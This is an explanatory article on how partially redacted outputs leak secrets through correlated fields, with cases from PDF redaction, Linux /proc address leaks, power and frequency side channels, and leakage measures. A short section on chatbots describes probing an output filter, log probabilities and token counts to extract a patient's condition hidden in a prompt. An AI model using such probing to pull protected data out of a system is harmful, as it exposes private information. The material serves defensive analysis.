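# Information leakage through correlated fields after partial redaction

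## What partial redaction is and how it fails

Redaction means removing or hiding chosen information in a document or other output before it reaches people who have no right to that information. The word once meant editing in general. Kaur (2025), in *Word of the Week*, traces the narrower meaning to the middle of the twentieth century and connects the black rectangle with the photocopier and the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which gave the American public a right to see government records. Computer systems also redact when they blank out a database column, replace a detailed error message with a vague one, or cut a sentence from a chatbot's answer. Most of the output usually stays visible, and it may depend on the information that was removed.

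Suppose a clinic sends a transport firm a list of patients who need a lift home. The clinic's system blanks out each patient's condition, because drivers don't need to know it. It shows the department, so that the driver can find the right door, and the length of the visit, so that the car comes at the right time. A driver who reads "kidney department" can rule out most conditions. If the visit is long, and the driver knows that dialysis takes far longer than a check on kidney stones, the driver can infer that the patient probably has kidney failure, even though the condition was fully redacted and nobody broke into the system.

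The condition is the *secret*, the value that an observer must not learn, whether it appears as a word, a billing code or a doctor's abbreviation. An *observer* is anyone who can see some of the system's outputs but is not entitled to the secret, including the driver, the dispatcher and anyone who reads the transport firm's old emails. A *field* is one separately observable part of an output. Condition, department and length are fields, and so are things nobody designed as data, such as the file's size and the minute it arrives. A *channel* is the means by which fields reach the observer, such as the list itself, a log or a network connection.

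*Partial redaction* means hiding or altering some of the fields that depend on a secret while leaving others visible. A *correlated field* is a visible field whose value changes with the secret. The secret may determine the value exactly, as when a fixed rule assigns each condition to a department. It may also affect the value only on average, as with visit length, since some dialysis sessions end early and some quick checks run long. *Residual leakage* is what an observer can still learn about the secret after the redaction.

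Hiding a field is therefore different from hiding the secret. Anyone can check that a field is hidden by looking at its column, but whether the secret is hidden depends on everything the driver sees, taken together, and on what the driver already knew about kidneys.

Controlling who may open which file does not prevent these leaks, because access control restricts the release of information "but not its propagation" (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*). The clinic's scheduling program has to read a patient's condition to book the right department, so the condition affects the booking even if the program never copies it anywhere. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow, in which a program tests a secret value and does something visible only if the test succeeds. Inaction also reveals information. If the clinic texts a fasting reminder only to patients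 with certain conditions, anyone who sees that no reminder was sent can rule those conditions out.

### How a redaction fails

The crudest failure is to cover a value without removing it. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that social media users could read blacked-out text in one civil-case document by copying and pasting it elsewhere. This is possible because a PDF can hold both a sentence and a black rectangle drawn on top of it. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two only drew the rectangle. They also surveyed millions of public documents and found over 6,000 redactions with the text still underneath. The same mistake can happen on paper. Kaur recalls that Sony revealed confidential facts about its PlayStation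 business in 2023 because someone had redacted them with a black marker pen. The clinic would make this mistake if it sent the condition to the driver's phone in white text on a white background.

Even when a value is properly deleted from one place, a copy elsewhere can still reveal it. Kaur reports that President Trump's name was missing from one version of a document in the Epstein files but legible in another, and that US agencies have over the years blacked out different parts of the same files at different times. A reader with both versions can use each to fill gaps in the other. The copy may also be in the same file in a different encoding. Text-recognition software typically adds a searchable text layer to a scanned page, and painting over the image leaves that layer unchanged. At the clinic, the surviving copy might be a billing code in the same row or the subject line of an email.

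Suppose that the clinic has removed the value and every copy of it. The department and the length of the visit are still there, and each still depends on the condition. This is the failure by correlated field, and it also occurs in redacted documents. Most redaction tools that actually delete a word from a PDF leave a gap of about the same width, so that the rest of the line stays in place. In an ordinary version of the Times New Roman typeface, the letters i, j, l and t share one width, while m has a width that no other letter shares. The words "martian", "templar" and "mineral" would leave identical gaps, while "cat" would leave a narrower one. An observer with a list of candidate names can measure the gap and rule out the names that do not fit.

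Bland and colleagues also found a finer trace in PDFs saved from Microsoft Word. Word works from left to right along each line and keeps a running total of the tiny differences between its own letter widths and those of the font. When the total grows too large, Word shifts a letter to compensate. The letters of a name add to that total, so the shifts in the visible letters after the name depend on the name. If someone redacts the document after exporting it, several of the tools delete the name but preserve the shifts. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document leaves enough evidence about a missing surname to single out one person among 8,000 candidates. Kaur credits Adobe with effective redaction tools since 2006. That seems right for protection against copying and pasting, but Adobe's tool still left the approximate width of the gap in the tests by Bland and colleagues.

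The failures call for different searches. Searching the clinic's output for "kidney failure", in every spelling and every code, will find a value left in place and may well find a surviving copy. It will never find a correlated field that reads "long visit", because no part of that text matches the secret. Finding a correlated field requires working out which outputs would change if the secret changed, and the most direct way to do that is to run the system twice with only the secret changed.

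The line between a copy and a correlated field is not perfectly sharp. A billing code that stands for exactly one condition is a copy in different notation. A code that covers a dozen related conditions only narrows the possibilities, as the department does. One could call a copy the extreme case of a correlated field, in which the visible value completely determines the secret. In practice, the useful test for a copy is whether a fixed table or decoding rule recovers the secret outright.

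### Covert channels

None of these failures requires a program designed to leak data, as a *covert channel* does. In a covert channel, a program deliberately sends a secret by a route that was not meant for communication. The idea goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who runs a service written by someone else and has to let it read confidential data. The service could pass the data to the service's owner by writing a file or sending a message, but the operating system can forbid both. It could also encode the data in the amount of the bill, transmit it one bit at a time by locking and unlocking a file that another program keeps trying to open, or vary its load on the machine so that a program running alongside can detect the slowdowns.

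The terms have changed since Lampson's paper. Lampson used "covert" for channels such as the machine's load, which serve no informational purpose, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and the locked file as a "storage" channel. Sabelfeld and Myers use "covert" for any mechanism whose main purpose is something other than carrying information, including running time and power consumption, whether or not anybody is signalling. For someone judging a redaction, it is more useful to distinguish deliberate leaks from accidental ones, because a deliberate sender can choose a code. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send data reliably through any nonzero effect on the machine, however faint, although the rate may be very low.

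The length of a clinic visit is a correlated field when dialysis simply takes a long time. It becomes a covert channel if a malicious supplier wrote the scheduling program to adjust the reported lengths so that they encode other patients' conditions, including those of patients who never needed a lift. The clinic can study past visits to estimate what lengths reveal in the first case, but such a study is worthless against a malicious supplier, where the relevant measure is the most information the field could carry.

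Lampson proposed a remedy called masking, in which the customer determines everything that the service feeds into such a channel. The operating system enforces the customer's choice, slowing the service down if necessary. The clinic could likewise send drivers the appointment length its own staff had booked and ignore the program's figure. The supplier could then no longer use the length to leak information, but the booked length would still be longer for dialysis and could still reveal the treatment to drivers.

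### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a standard that rules out every one of these leaks. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group can see. Formally, for any sequence of commands, every member of the second group must receive the same output whether the system runs the full sequence or the sequence with the first group's commands removed.

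Later research on programs applies the idea to data. *Noninterference* then means that changing the secret changes nothing an observer can see. Write s(m) for everything that the driver sees when the patient's condition is m, with all else held equal. The clinic's list satisfies noninterference if

s(m) = s(n) for every pair of conditions m and n.

It plainly fails, since a patient with kidney failure and a patient with eczema go to different departments.

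The guarantee also covers only the observer that the analysis describes. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which draws its power from the terminal it sits in. A program that is secure on an abstract computer may leak information on such a card, because the terminal can measure the current. If the clinic's analysis of s(m) leaves out the time at which the list arrives, a proof of noninterference does not protect against a driver who notes that time. Goguen and Meseguer excluded from their approach cases where someone infers forbidden information, by logic or statistics, from information that the policy permits. Once the clinic authorises drivers to see the department, anything a driver concludes from it is an inference of this kind.

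Few useful systems could fully satisfy noninterference. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* lists everyday programs that have to release something about a secret. A statistics office publishes the average of confidential salaries. A log-in page that rejects a wrong password reveals that the real one is something else. The clinic's list also has to release something, because the driver needs to know which door to go to and the right door depends on the condition. To satisfy noninterference, the list would have to send every car to the same place.

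What remains possible is to decide how much to release and to insist on no more. Sabelfeld and Sands describe an observer's knowledge as a sorting of the possible secrets into groups whose members the observer cannot tell apart. An observer who knows nothing has a single group with every value in it. One who has learned only whether a secret number is odd or even has two groups, and one who knows the secret exactly has a separate group for each value. A clinic that accepts the release of the department can now state its aim precisely:

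s(m) = s(n) whenever m and n belong to the same department.

Under this rule, the driver must not be able to tell kidney failure from kidney stones. The department column meets this requirement, but the length of the visit does not. Because visit lengths vary, the comparison has to cover the full distribution of lengths for each condition, and a driver who collects the same patient every week sees more of that distribution than one who comes once. How much a field narrows the driver's guess also depends on how common each condition is, so expressing it requires probabilities.

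Even a precise limit on disclosure can fail if the observer can influence what is disclosed. Suppose a shop's logs keep at most four digits of a card number for each purchase. Sabelfeld and Sands note that someone who can choose which four digits the logs keep can collect the whole number over several purchases.

### Language-model services

Services built on language models, such as chatbots, produce many data fields besides the text on the screen. A language model is a program that continues text, reading and writing it in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. The prompt is the text the model receives, which may include instructions and records that the user never sees. The service selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

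Some services return these probabilities with the reply, for the selected token and a few likely alternatives. They usually give the *log probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for a certain token, about −0.69 for a token with a 50% chance, and lower for less likely tokens. Suppose the clinic runs a chatbot whose prompt contains the patient's record and an instruction never to mention the condition. The chatbot may refuse in the same words for every patient, while the probabilities of words it did not write change with the record.

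Because the model produces one token at a time, many services send the reply the same way, which is called *streaming*. Each piece has its own size and arrival time, so a single answer becomes a long row of fields.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The service may show the trace in full, summarise it or hide it. A service that hides the trace but charges for its tokens commonly reports how many there were. That count can leak information about the hidden text, as the bill could in Lampson's example, although here no program is trying to signal.

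An AI agent is a language model that can act through other programs by making *tool calls*, which are requests with arguments to which the other program returns a result. If the clinic's chatbot looks up free dialysis slots before it replies "I can offer you Tuesday", the tool call names the treatment even though the reply is harmless. The call may well be stored in a log that more people can read than the clinic realises.

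An *output filter* is a separate check, such as a list of forbidden words or a second model, that passes, edits or blocks each reply. Its decision is also a field that can leak information. If the clinic's filter blocks only replies that contain the patient's actual condition, a caller can ask the chatbot to repeat disease names one at a time and learn the condition from the one that is blocked.

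## Finding every output that depends on the secret: cases from operating systems

A text search misses correlated fields, so anyone checking a redaction needs to start from the secret and list every output that depends on it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the secret and the observer together. The patient's condition and the driver make one pair, and the condition and the clinic's receptionist make another. Each pair needs its own list.
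2. Find everything that reads the secret, whether a program or a person, and write down what each one then produces or does. Repeat this for the results, until every branch ends in something that an outsider could see. Include actions that happen only for some values of the secret, such as the clinic's fasting reminder.
3. Record who can read each visible result, and where. A value that appears in two places gets two entries, because the two places may have different permissions.
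4. Go through the list again whenever the secret, the observers or the code change.

In the second step, people can easily overlook values that nobody meant to publish. At the clinic, the weekly total of dialysis trips depends on the condition, like the billing code and the department. If the total rises from 14 to 15 on the day a new passenger joins, the driver can guess the passenger's condition. The time of the last edit to a booking also depends on the condition if staff always return to dialysis bookings to add a machine number. An error message belongs on the list if only some conditions trigger it. Resource use belongs there too, such as the extra time needed to produce a report for a patient with a long history. Even a "details withheld" flag reveals something about the illness if the clinic sets it only for certain illnesses. For an AI agent, the list would also include its tool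 calls and logs.

Linux is a good example because its developers argue in public and keep their old patches. The kernel, the core of the operating system, provides a directory called /proc, whose files contain information about running programs. Each running program, or process, has an identifying number (PID) and a subdirectory named after that number. The file /proc/PID/stat is one long line of figures about the process, and tools such as ps, which lists processes, get their columns from files like it.

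### Why an address is a secret

Some attacks use a bug to make a program jump to code the attacker has chosen, so the attacker has to know where that code is in memory. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at different random addresses each time it starts. An attacker who has to guess an address will usually guess wrong and crash the program, but one leaked address can remove that protection.

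The kernel can randomise its own position as well. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues (2020), in *PLATYPUS*, a paper on attacks through processor power, describe how Linux does it: the kernel picks one of 512 starting positions, spaced two megabytes apart, and moves as a single block. The distance from the start of the block to any given function is therefore the same wherever the block lands. If an observer sees the address *a* of a function that lies at a known distance *d* from the start, then

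start of kernel = *a* − *d*,

and the observer can work out where the rest of the kernel's code and data are. The secret is a choice among 512 possibilities, and any single kernel address gives it away completely.

### The patches of 2009 and 2011

In 2009 any user of a Linux machine could read four addresses in the stat file of any other user's process. Two of them, eip and esp, came from the processor's registers. The eip field held the address of the instruction the process was executing, and esp held the current top of its stack, the memory that holds its unfinished work. The third, start_stack, was the address where the stack began. The fourth, wchan ("wait channel"), was the address of the kernel function in which a sleeping process was waiting.

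Edge (2009), in *proc: avoid information leaks to non-privileged processes*, restricted all four, citing a public demonstration that reading eip repeatedly could defeat randomisation. After the patch, the kernel revealed them only to a reader with permission to inspect the process as a debugger does (ptrace). Ordinary users generally have that permission for their own processes, and the administrator has it for all of them.

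The wait channel also had its own file, /proc/PID/wchan, where the kernel translated the address into the function's name, or printed the raw address if it found no name. Edge's first draft (2009) applied the permission check to the whole file. The merged patch applied it only to the raw address, so everyone could still read the names.

The merged patch also missed start_code and end_code, two fields in the file it was protecting. They mark where a program's own code begins and ends, so they disclose what randomisation is supposed to hide. Cook (2011) protected both fields two years later in *proc: protect mm start_code/end_code*. Edge's description starts with fields already known from earlier attacks and a conference talk, and adds start_stack. Starting instead by identifying which outputs depend on where a process sits in memory would probably have turned up start_code as well.

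Cook replaced the hidden values with 1 for readers without permission. A 0 would have made ps and killall misbehave, because they treat a process with a start_code of 0 as a kernel process. Any placeholder has to be a value that existing programs will not misinterpret.

### The kernel's address in 2015

Six years after Edge's patch, the wchan field in /proc/PID/stat still contained an absolute kernel address. Molnar (2015), in *fs/proc, core/debug: Don't expose absolute kernel addresses via wchan*, demonstrated this by reading the stat file of his own command shell. One short command printed an address inside the kernel, from which any local user could compute the kernel's random offset. (Molnar's text calls wchan the 30th field of the line, while his command reads the 35th. Whoever makes an inventory should check positions against real output.)

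Edge's permission check was working as written. It tested whether the reader was allowed to inspect the process, and Molnar was allowed to inspect his own shell. The check suited the situation in 2009, when the secret was the memory layout of a process and the observer was another user. In 2015 the secret was the layout of the kernel, and the observers included every user on the machine. The check was useless against them because each user owns at least one process and can read its stat file, and all processes share one kernel, so attackers could get the address they needed from their own processes. A value can become sensitive with no change to the field itself, because a kernel address is worth hiding only once the kernel's location varies.

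An early version of the fix replaced the number in stat with a constant 0. Testing showed that procps, the package that contains ps, used the field as a flag. A nonzero value generally meant that /proc/PID/wchan had a name worth fetching. In the fourth version of the patch, Molnar (2015) therefore printed 1 if the process was waiting and 0 if it was not, which removed the address and kept the old tools working.

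The fourth version also dropped the permission check from /proc/PID/wchan, and Molnar did not notice. He had tested the patch by running ps, which looked at the flag first. The check still applied to the flag, so it read 0 for other users' processes and ps showed no name for them. Anyone who opened /proc/PID/wchan directly could read the name. Another developer, Andrey Ryabinin, pointed out the missing check, and Molnar sent a fifth version 80 minutes after the fourth.

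The old check had covered only the raw number, so the names had been public since Edge's patch, and the fourth version would have left them public. The fifth version applied the check to all the output and printed a 0 whenever there was no name to show. It therefore closed the older leak of names as well as the one the draft had introduced. The main Linux kernel tree contains the patch. When testing a redaction, it helps to read each output directly, because a tool that combines two fields can hide a leak in one when the other is redacted.

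### Names, raw numbers and the proposal to blank both

Horn (2016), in a reply about eip and esp, suggested that replacing a function's address with its name might still leak the kernel's position. To find the function, the kernel read a saved address from the sleeping process's stack without making sure that the process stayed asleep. If the process woke at the wrong moment, the kernel could read a different value from that spot, possibly one that the process's owner had supplied. A name would then appear only if the supplied value pointed into kernel code, so the owner could test guesses about the kernel's position. Horn wrote only that this might be possible and gave no demonstration.

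A code cleanup later exposed the raw address again. *proc/wchan: Use printk format instead of lookup_symbol_name()* (Deller, 2020) replaced the code that looked up names with a standard print format. Its description mentions no change in behaviour, and the change was merged into the kernel. But the standard format prints the address when it finds no name, so from version 5.12 the file could again show kernel addresses to anyone with permission to read it. The leak was in an error path that runs only when a look-up fails, so a test in which every look-up succeeds would not have caught it.

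In September 2021 Kees Cook, who had written the 2011 patch, proposed that both the file and the flag should always read 0 (Cook, 2021, *proc: Disable /proc/$pid/wchan*). Cook argued that the feature had been broken by default on ordinary 64-bit PCs for four years and could still reveal either an address or some information about what the kernel was doing. Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, agreed that the value should always be 0.

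Vito Caputo, who had reported the returning addresses, disagreed. Caputo (2021) replied that, as a system administrator, he regularly looked at the wait channel first when a server was failing. The standard manual for ps documents it, and it does not reduce performance. He was not worried about leaking function names and asked only that the kernel stop printing addresses. He would even have accepted output that gave only the type of request the process was waiting on, and so would Cook. Horn suggested a third option, requiring administrator rights to read the wait channel, as another /proc file already did.

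Cook withdrew the proposal less than seven hours after sending it, because it would have visibly broken existing programs. A week later Stephen Brennan added that his team, which diagnosed faults on production systems, stored regular snapshots of the field. He also disputed that the field had been broken for four years, because it worked under a kernel setting that Ubuntu and many other distributions used. Cook replied (2021) that the developers had moved to repairing the feature, as people clearly still used it.

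On the evidence in the thread, the users had the better case. With the permission check in place, the only ordinary users who can read the name are those who may inspect the process anyway, and the name discloses the kernel's position only if something like Horn's race works. In the same thread, Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, outlined a fix for that, in which the kernel would look only at a process that was certain to stay asleep. Compatibility can justify keeping a field like this one, but it doesn't affect how much the field leaks. An inventory should therefore record the two separately, so that a field kept for old programs isn't later mistaken for a harmless one.

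Kernel developers reverted Deller's change in October 2021. Cook called the leak a regression in *Revert "proc/wchan"* (2021), and the restored code checks the reader's permission before printing either a name or a 0. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_wchan(5)* (2026) still describes the file's content as a symbolic name and makes access subject to a ptrace check. Kernel developers never merged the proposal to blank the flag in /proc/PID/stat.

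### Keystrokes in the system's counters

Some fields depend on a secret only because they record that something happened. When someone presses a key, the keyboard sends the processor a signal called an interrupt, and the file /proc/interrupts keeps a count of interrupts from each device. In November 2011, any user on a Linux machine could read that file.

Vasiliy Kulikov of Openwall noticed that a second user could watch this count while a password window was open and learn the password's length from how much the count rose. In *proc: restrict access to /proc/interrupts* (Kulikov, 2011), he proposed a one-line patch that would let only the administrator read the file.

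In the first reply, 21 minutes later, Valdis Kletnieks pointed out that the patch left the same information in the timestamps of terminal devices, the special files through which Linux handles typed text. Their last-modified time changes as somebody types. Kulikov agreed and added that he had overlooked /proc/stat, which contains the same interrupt counters. By the next day, Kulikov's *CVE request* (2011) listed two more files, /proc/PID/sched and /proc/PID/schedstat. Their counters record how the kernel shares out processor time, and they also let an observer count the characters typed into a password window. None of these had a fix at the time.

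Kletnieks and Kulikov disagreed about how much this mattered. Kletnieks complained of "whack-a-mole" and argued that a user with malicious code already running on the machine is a far bigger problem than a known password length. A long enough password is safe even if everyone knows its length. Kulikov conceded that length alone does little harm, but he was concerned about timing. Fingers take longer to move between some keys than others, so the gaps between keystrokes are statistical evidence of which keys were pressed. He cited research according to which repeated observation can recover the exact password. A public count reveals timing because an observer who reads it often enough learns when each increase occurred.

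The maintainers were reluctant to change any of it. Kroah-Hartman (2011), replying to the CVE request, wrote that the terminal timestamps had to stay because changing them would break compatibility, and that interrupt counts were a valuable debugging tool. Kulikov had suggested showing zeros to ordinary users, but Cox (2011), in the same thread, objected that a false zero misleads people and preferred that security-minded distributions restrict the file's permissions themselves. He also proposed rounding the values, with a setting that administrators could adjust and that was off by default. He doubted that interrupt counts matched keystroke counts on a USB keyboard.

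Another idea was for programs to generate random processor activity while handling a password. Kulikov thought it unrealistic to expect this of every developer, and noted that the other programs involved would still reveal the activity. For Openwall's own Linux distribution, *procfs and tty timing infoleaks* (Kulikov, 2011) proposed restricting the files, zeroing the terminal times and altering procps to work with these changes. A small distribution can do this because it controls both the kernel and the tools. The interrupt counts got their entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, *CVE-2011-4915* (2020), more than eight years after the discussion.

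Kletnieks's complaint was a fair description of what happens without an inventory. Within a day, one proposed restriction had led to a list of five places with much the same information. But that is a reason to list the places before restricting any of them. Kulikov similarly replied that a subsystem with scattered flaws needs a redesign or a more careful audit.

### Processor power and clock frequency

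Molnar's patch removed the kernel's position from /proc/PID/stat, but users could also infer it from the processor's power consumption. Intel processors have an energy counter as part of Running Average Power Limit, a mechanism that keeps the chip within its power and heat limits. A Linux driver let any user read the counter through a file outside /proc. Lipp and colleagues found that the counter for the processor's cores updated every 50 microseconds, twenty times as often as Intel's documentation stated.

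Power use depends on the data because switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes energy. The differences are tiny, so the researchers averaged over a very large number of repetitions. Accessing an unused kernel address triggers a longer search than accessing one in use, which uses more power. The researchers compared power use across the candidate addresses and found the kernel's position in 20 seconds on average, succeeding in all 500 runs, on machines with a protection called page-table isolation switched off. With the machine at half load, the success rate fell to 22%, and ten times as many measurements raised it only to 46%.

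They also recovered encryption keys. One target was an SGX enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. Extracting an AES key from it took 26 hours of measurement in quiet conditions and 277 hours in realistic ones. For a key inside the Linux kernel, 50 hours of measurement gave 15 of the 16 bytes, with the correct value of the last byte ranked second. Extracting an RSA key took only 100 minutes, but that attack required control of the operating system.

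The AES attacks require the victim to do a lot of encryption. The 26-hour attack used two million measurements, each covering 16,384 encryptions of 16 kilobytes, so the enclave had to encrypt more than 500 terabytes of data that the attacker knew. Few real services would do that for a stranger. The attack on the kernel's position needs no such work from the victim and takes 20 seconds, so it is more worrying for an ordinary machine.

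Intel confirmed the findings, which became public in November 2020. It issued processor updates that blur the reported energy when SGX is in use, which makes it harder to distinguish runs of the same instruction on different data. On the processor where Lipp and colleagues tried the update, it made no significant difference to the attack that finds the kernel's position in memory, and Intel had not claimed that it would. A separate change to the Linux driver stopped ordinary users from reading the energy counter, but an attacker who controls the operating system can still read it directly.

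The energy counter was only one of the fields that depend on power. When a processor nears its power limit, it lowers its clock frequency, and programs take longer to finish. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that on Intel and AMD processors the data being processed can affect the frequency through power use. An observer with no access to the counter, or even to the machine, can therefore learn from running time what the counter would have shown.

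Wang and colleagues attacked SIKE, an encryption scheme that experts then considered a candidate for resisting quantum computers. Its code was "constant-time", meaning the number of processor cycles does not depend on the key. But a fixed number of cycles takes longer at a lower frequency. They chose messages that turned a guess about one bit of the key into many thousands of high-power or low-power operations, and they extracted the full key by timing a server's replies remotely.

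According to the researchers' page, *Hertzbleed Attack* (2022), Intel and AMD planned no processor updates. Intel published advice for programmers, and Cloudflare and Microsoft added a check to their versions of SIKE that rejects the specially chosen messages, which slowed the affected operation by 5% and 11% respectively. Turning off the processor's frequency boost usually stops the leak, but the researchers advise against it because it slows everything down. An Intel director quoted in Dark Reading's *'Hertzbleed' Side-Channel Attack Threatens Cryptographic Keys for Servers* did not believe the attack was practical outside a laboratory and said that code hardened against power analysis was not vulnerable.

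Researchers have since broken SIKE, the only target demonstrated in 2022, by unrelated mathematical means. But the Hertzbleed team reported in 2023 that the effect extends to other encryption schemes and to the contents of web pages in Chrome. It is still unclear how many programs are exposed in practice. *Hertzbleed Attack* tells developers of constant-time libraries that their libraries are probably affected but only perhaps vulnerable. An inventory therefore needs separate resource-use entries for energy, frequency and running time, each with its own readers, because restricting access to one does not restrict access to the others.

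### The inventory for /proc

The table applies the procedure to the fields above. "Permitted readers" are those who pass the ptrace check, usually the process's owner and the administrator. The last two rows are outside /proc but are included because they depend on the same secrets.

| Field | Dependence on the secret | Readers before any restriction | State after each patch or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
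| eip, esp and start_stack in /proc/PID/stat | Addresses in the process, which reveal its layout | Everyone | 2009: permitted readers only |
| start_code and end_code in /proc/PID/stat | Location of the program's code | Everyone | 2009: missed. 2011: permitted readers only; others see 1 |
| wchan in /proc/PID/stat | Address in the kernel, which reveals the kernel's position | Everyone | 2009: permitted readers only, including each user for their own processes. 2015: 0/1 flag, no address. 2021: proposal to print only 0 rejected |
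| Function name in /proc/PID/wchan | Shows where in the kernel a process waits; might allow guesses at the kernel's position to be tested | Everyone | 2009: still open. 2015: permitted readers only. 2021: proposal to blank it rejected |
| Raw number in /proc/PID/wchan when no name exists | Address in the kernel | Everyone | 2009: permitted readers only. 2015: replaced by 0. Version 5.12: address visible again to permitted readers. October 2021: 0 again |
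| Keyboard counts in /proc/interrupts and interrupt counters in /proc/stat | Rise as someone types, which reveals password length and timing | Everyone | November 2011: patch for /proc/interrupts not applied; /proc/stat unchanged |
| /proc/PID/sched and /proc/PID/schedstat | Counters change as a program handles each key | Everyone | November 2011: no fix |
| Timestamps of terminal devices, in /dev | Change as someone types | Everyone, where the directory is readable | November 2011: kept for compatibility |
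| Intel energy counter, in /sys | Varies with the data and with which kernel addresses are in use | Everyone | After PLATYPUS: closed to ordinary users. Running time still carries related information |

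## Measuring what the remaining fields reveal

An inventory of the fields that depend on a secret can include both fields that reveal almost nothing about it and fields that disclose it. Distinguishing them requires measuring how much each field improves an observer's guess of the secret.

Suppose the clinic treats eight equally common conditions, two in each of its four departments. In every department, one condition usually needs a long visit and the other a short one. The driver sees only whether a visit is long or short, which is enough to pick the right one of a department's two conditions 90% of the time. Without the list, the driver's best guess at the condition is right one time in eight. Knowing the department raises that to one in two, and knowing the visit length as well raises it to nine in ten.

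### The chance of a correct guess

Write X for the secret and Y for everything the observer sees. P(x) is the probability of a particular secret x before any output arrives (the *prior*), and P(y|x) is the probability of the output y when the secret is x. An observer with one guess should name the likeliest secret, so the chance of being right beforehand is

V(X) = the largest P(x) over all secrets x.

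After seeing the output, the observer should name the secret that has the largest P(x) · P(y|x) for that output. The overall chance of being right is

V(X|Y) = the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest P(x) · P(y|x).

With both fields visible, the clinic has eight possible outputs, one for each pairing of a department with a length. Each contributes 1/8 × 0.9, for a total of 0.9. The remaining 10% is the *Bayes risk*, the smallest error any observer could achieve, which is the measure used in *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019).

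*Min-entropy leakage* expresses the improvement as a number of doublings:

min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) ).

Knowing the department makes a correct guess four times as likely, a leak of 2 bits. Knowing both fields makes it 7.2 times as likely, a leak of about 2.85 bits out of a possible 3. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed this measure in 2009 because the usual one gave poor guarantees against an observer who gets only one guess.

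### Mutual information and what an average hides

The customary measure was *mutual information*, which comes from the theory of communication. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty once the output is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. Eight equally likely conditions give 3 bits of uncertainty. The department removes 2 of them. A choice between two conditions at 90% and 10% still holds about 0.47 bits, so the two fields together reveal about 2.53 bits.

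Each measure suits a different observer. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) links mutual information to someone who can ask yes/no questions about the secret after seeing the output, and min-entropy leakage to someone who has one attempt at guessing it. Mutual information is therefore roughly the average number of questions the output saves. This makes it a reasonable measure for an investigator who can keep asking questions, but a poor one if the observer has only one try, as a thief might at an alarm code.

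*Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) uses an example from Smith to show how far mutual information and min-entropy leakage can diverge. The secret is a random 64-bit number. Program 1 prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program 2 always prints the last nine bits. Mutual information is about 8.17 bits for Program 1 and 9 bits for Program 2, so Program 2 leaks slightly more by that measure. But Program 1 reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while Program 2 always leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess at the full number has one chance in 36 quadrillion of being right. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for Program 1 and 9 bits for Program 2.

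Bultan presents min-entropy leakage as a measure of the worst case. That is only partly right, because the formula for V(X|Y) still averages over outputs. Suppose that a fault makes the clinic print the condition on 1% of its lists and nothing related to it on the rest. The chance of a correct guess rises from 12.5% to about 13.4%, and min-entropy leakage is a mere 0.1 bits, yet one patient in a hundred has lost the secret completely. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) deals with the same difficulty in a related measure by adding a *pointwise* version, which covers one output at a time. Anyone auditing a redaction can do something similar by recording the observer's best chance for each output and reporting the highest one beside the average. (In the eight-condition example it is 0.9 for every output, so there the average hides nothing.)

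### Maximal leakage

Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when a remaining field greatly changes the probability of a redacted value. Suppose 95% of the kidney department's patients have kidney stones and 5% have kidney failure. Learning that a patient's visit was long raises the probability of kidney failure from 5% to 32%. Kidney stones are still the best guess whatever the visit length, so the overall chance of a correct guess stays at 95% and min-entropy leakage is zero.

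Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, close this gap by letting the observer go after any fact that depends on the secret, including facts that the system's designers never thought of. *Maximal leakage* is the largest possible increase, again counted in doublings, in the chance of guessing such a fact. That sounds impossible to calculate, since there is no end of facts to consider, but they prove that it has a simple formula:

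L(X→Y) = log₂( the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest P(y|x) ),

where x runs over every secret that has some chance of occurring.

The visit length has two values. The largest P(y|x) is 0.9 for each, so the sum is 1.8 and the maximal leakage is about 0.85 bits, however common kidney failure is. If kidney stones came in 19 equally common varieties, every diagnosis in the department, including kidney failure, would cover 5% of passengers. A driver guessing the exact diagnosis would then be right 5% of the time without the length and 9% with it, which is 1.8 times as often. The proof by Issa and colleagues also divides the common secrets until all the pieces are equally rare.

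A designer can calculate maximal leakage without estimating how common each secret is, knowing only which secrets are possible and how the output depends on them. Issa and colleagues show that it stays the same if the observer gets several guesses, needs only to come close, or picks a target after seeing the output. It is never smaller than mutual information and can be larger by any factor. If the visit length pointed to the right condition only 55% of the time, mutual information would be 0.007 bits, which seems negligible, while maximal leakage would be 0.14 bits.

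Maximal leakage can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which gives a quick upper limit for any field. The 0/1 flag that Molnar left in the Linux stat file can leak at most one bit each time somebody reads it. The limit holds even if a malicious supplier designs the code.

| Measure | Question | Department | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess (0.125 beforehand) | How often is the best single guess right? | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
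| Min-entropy leakage | How many times does that chance double? | 2 bits | 0.85 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty disappears on average? | 2 bits | 0.53 bits | 2.53 bits |
| Maximal leakage | How many times can the chance of guessing any dependent fact double? | 2 bits | 0.85 bits | 2.85 bits |

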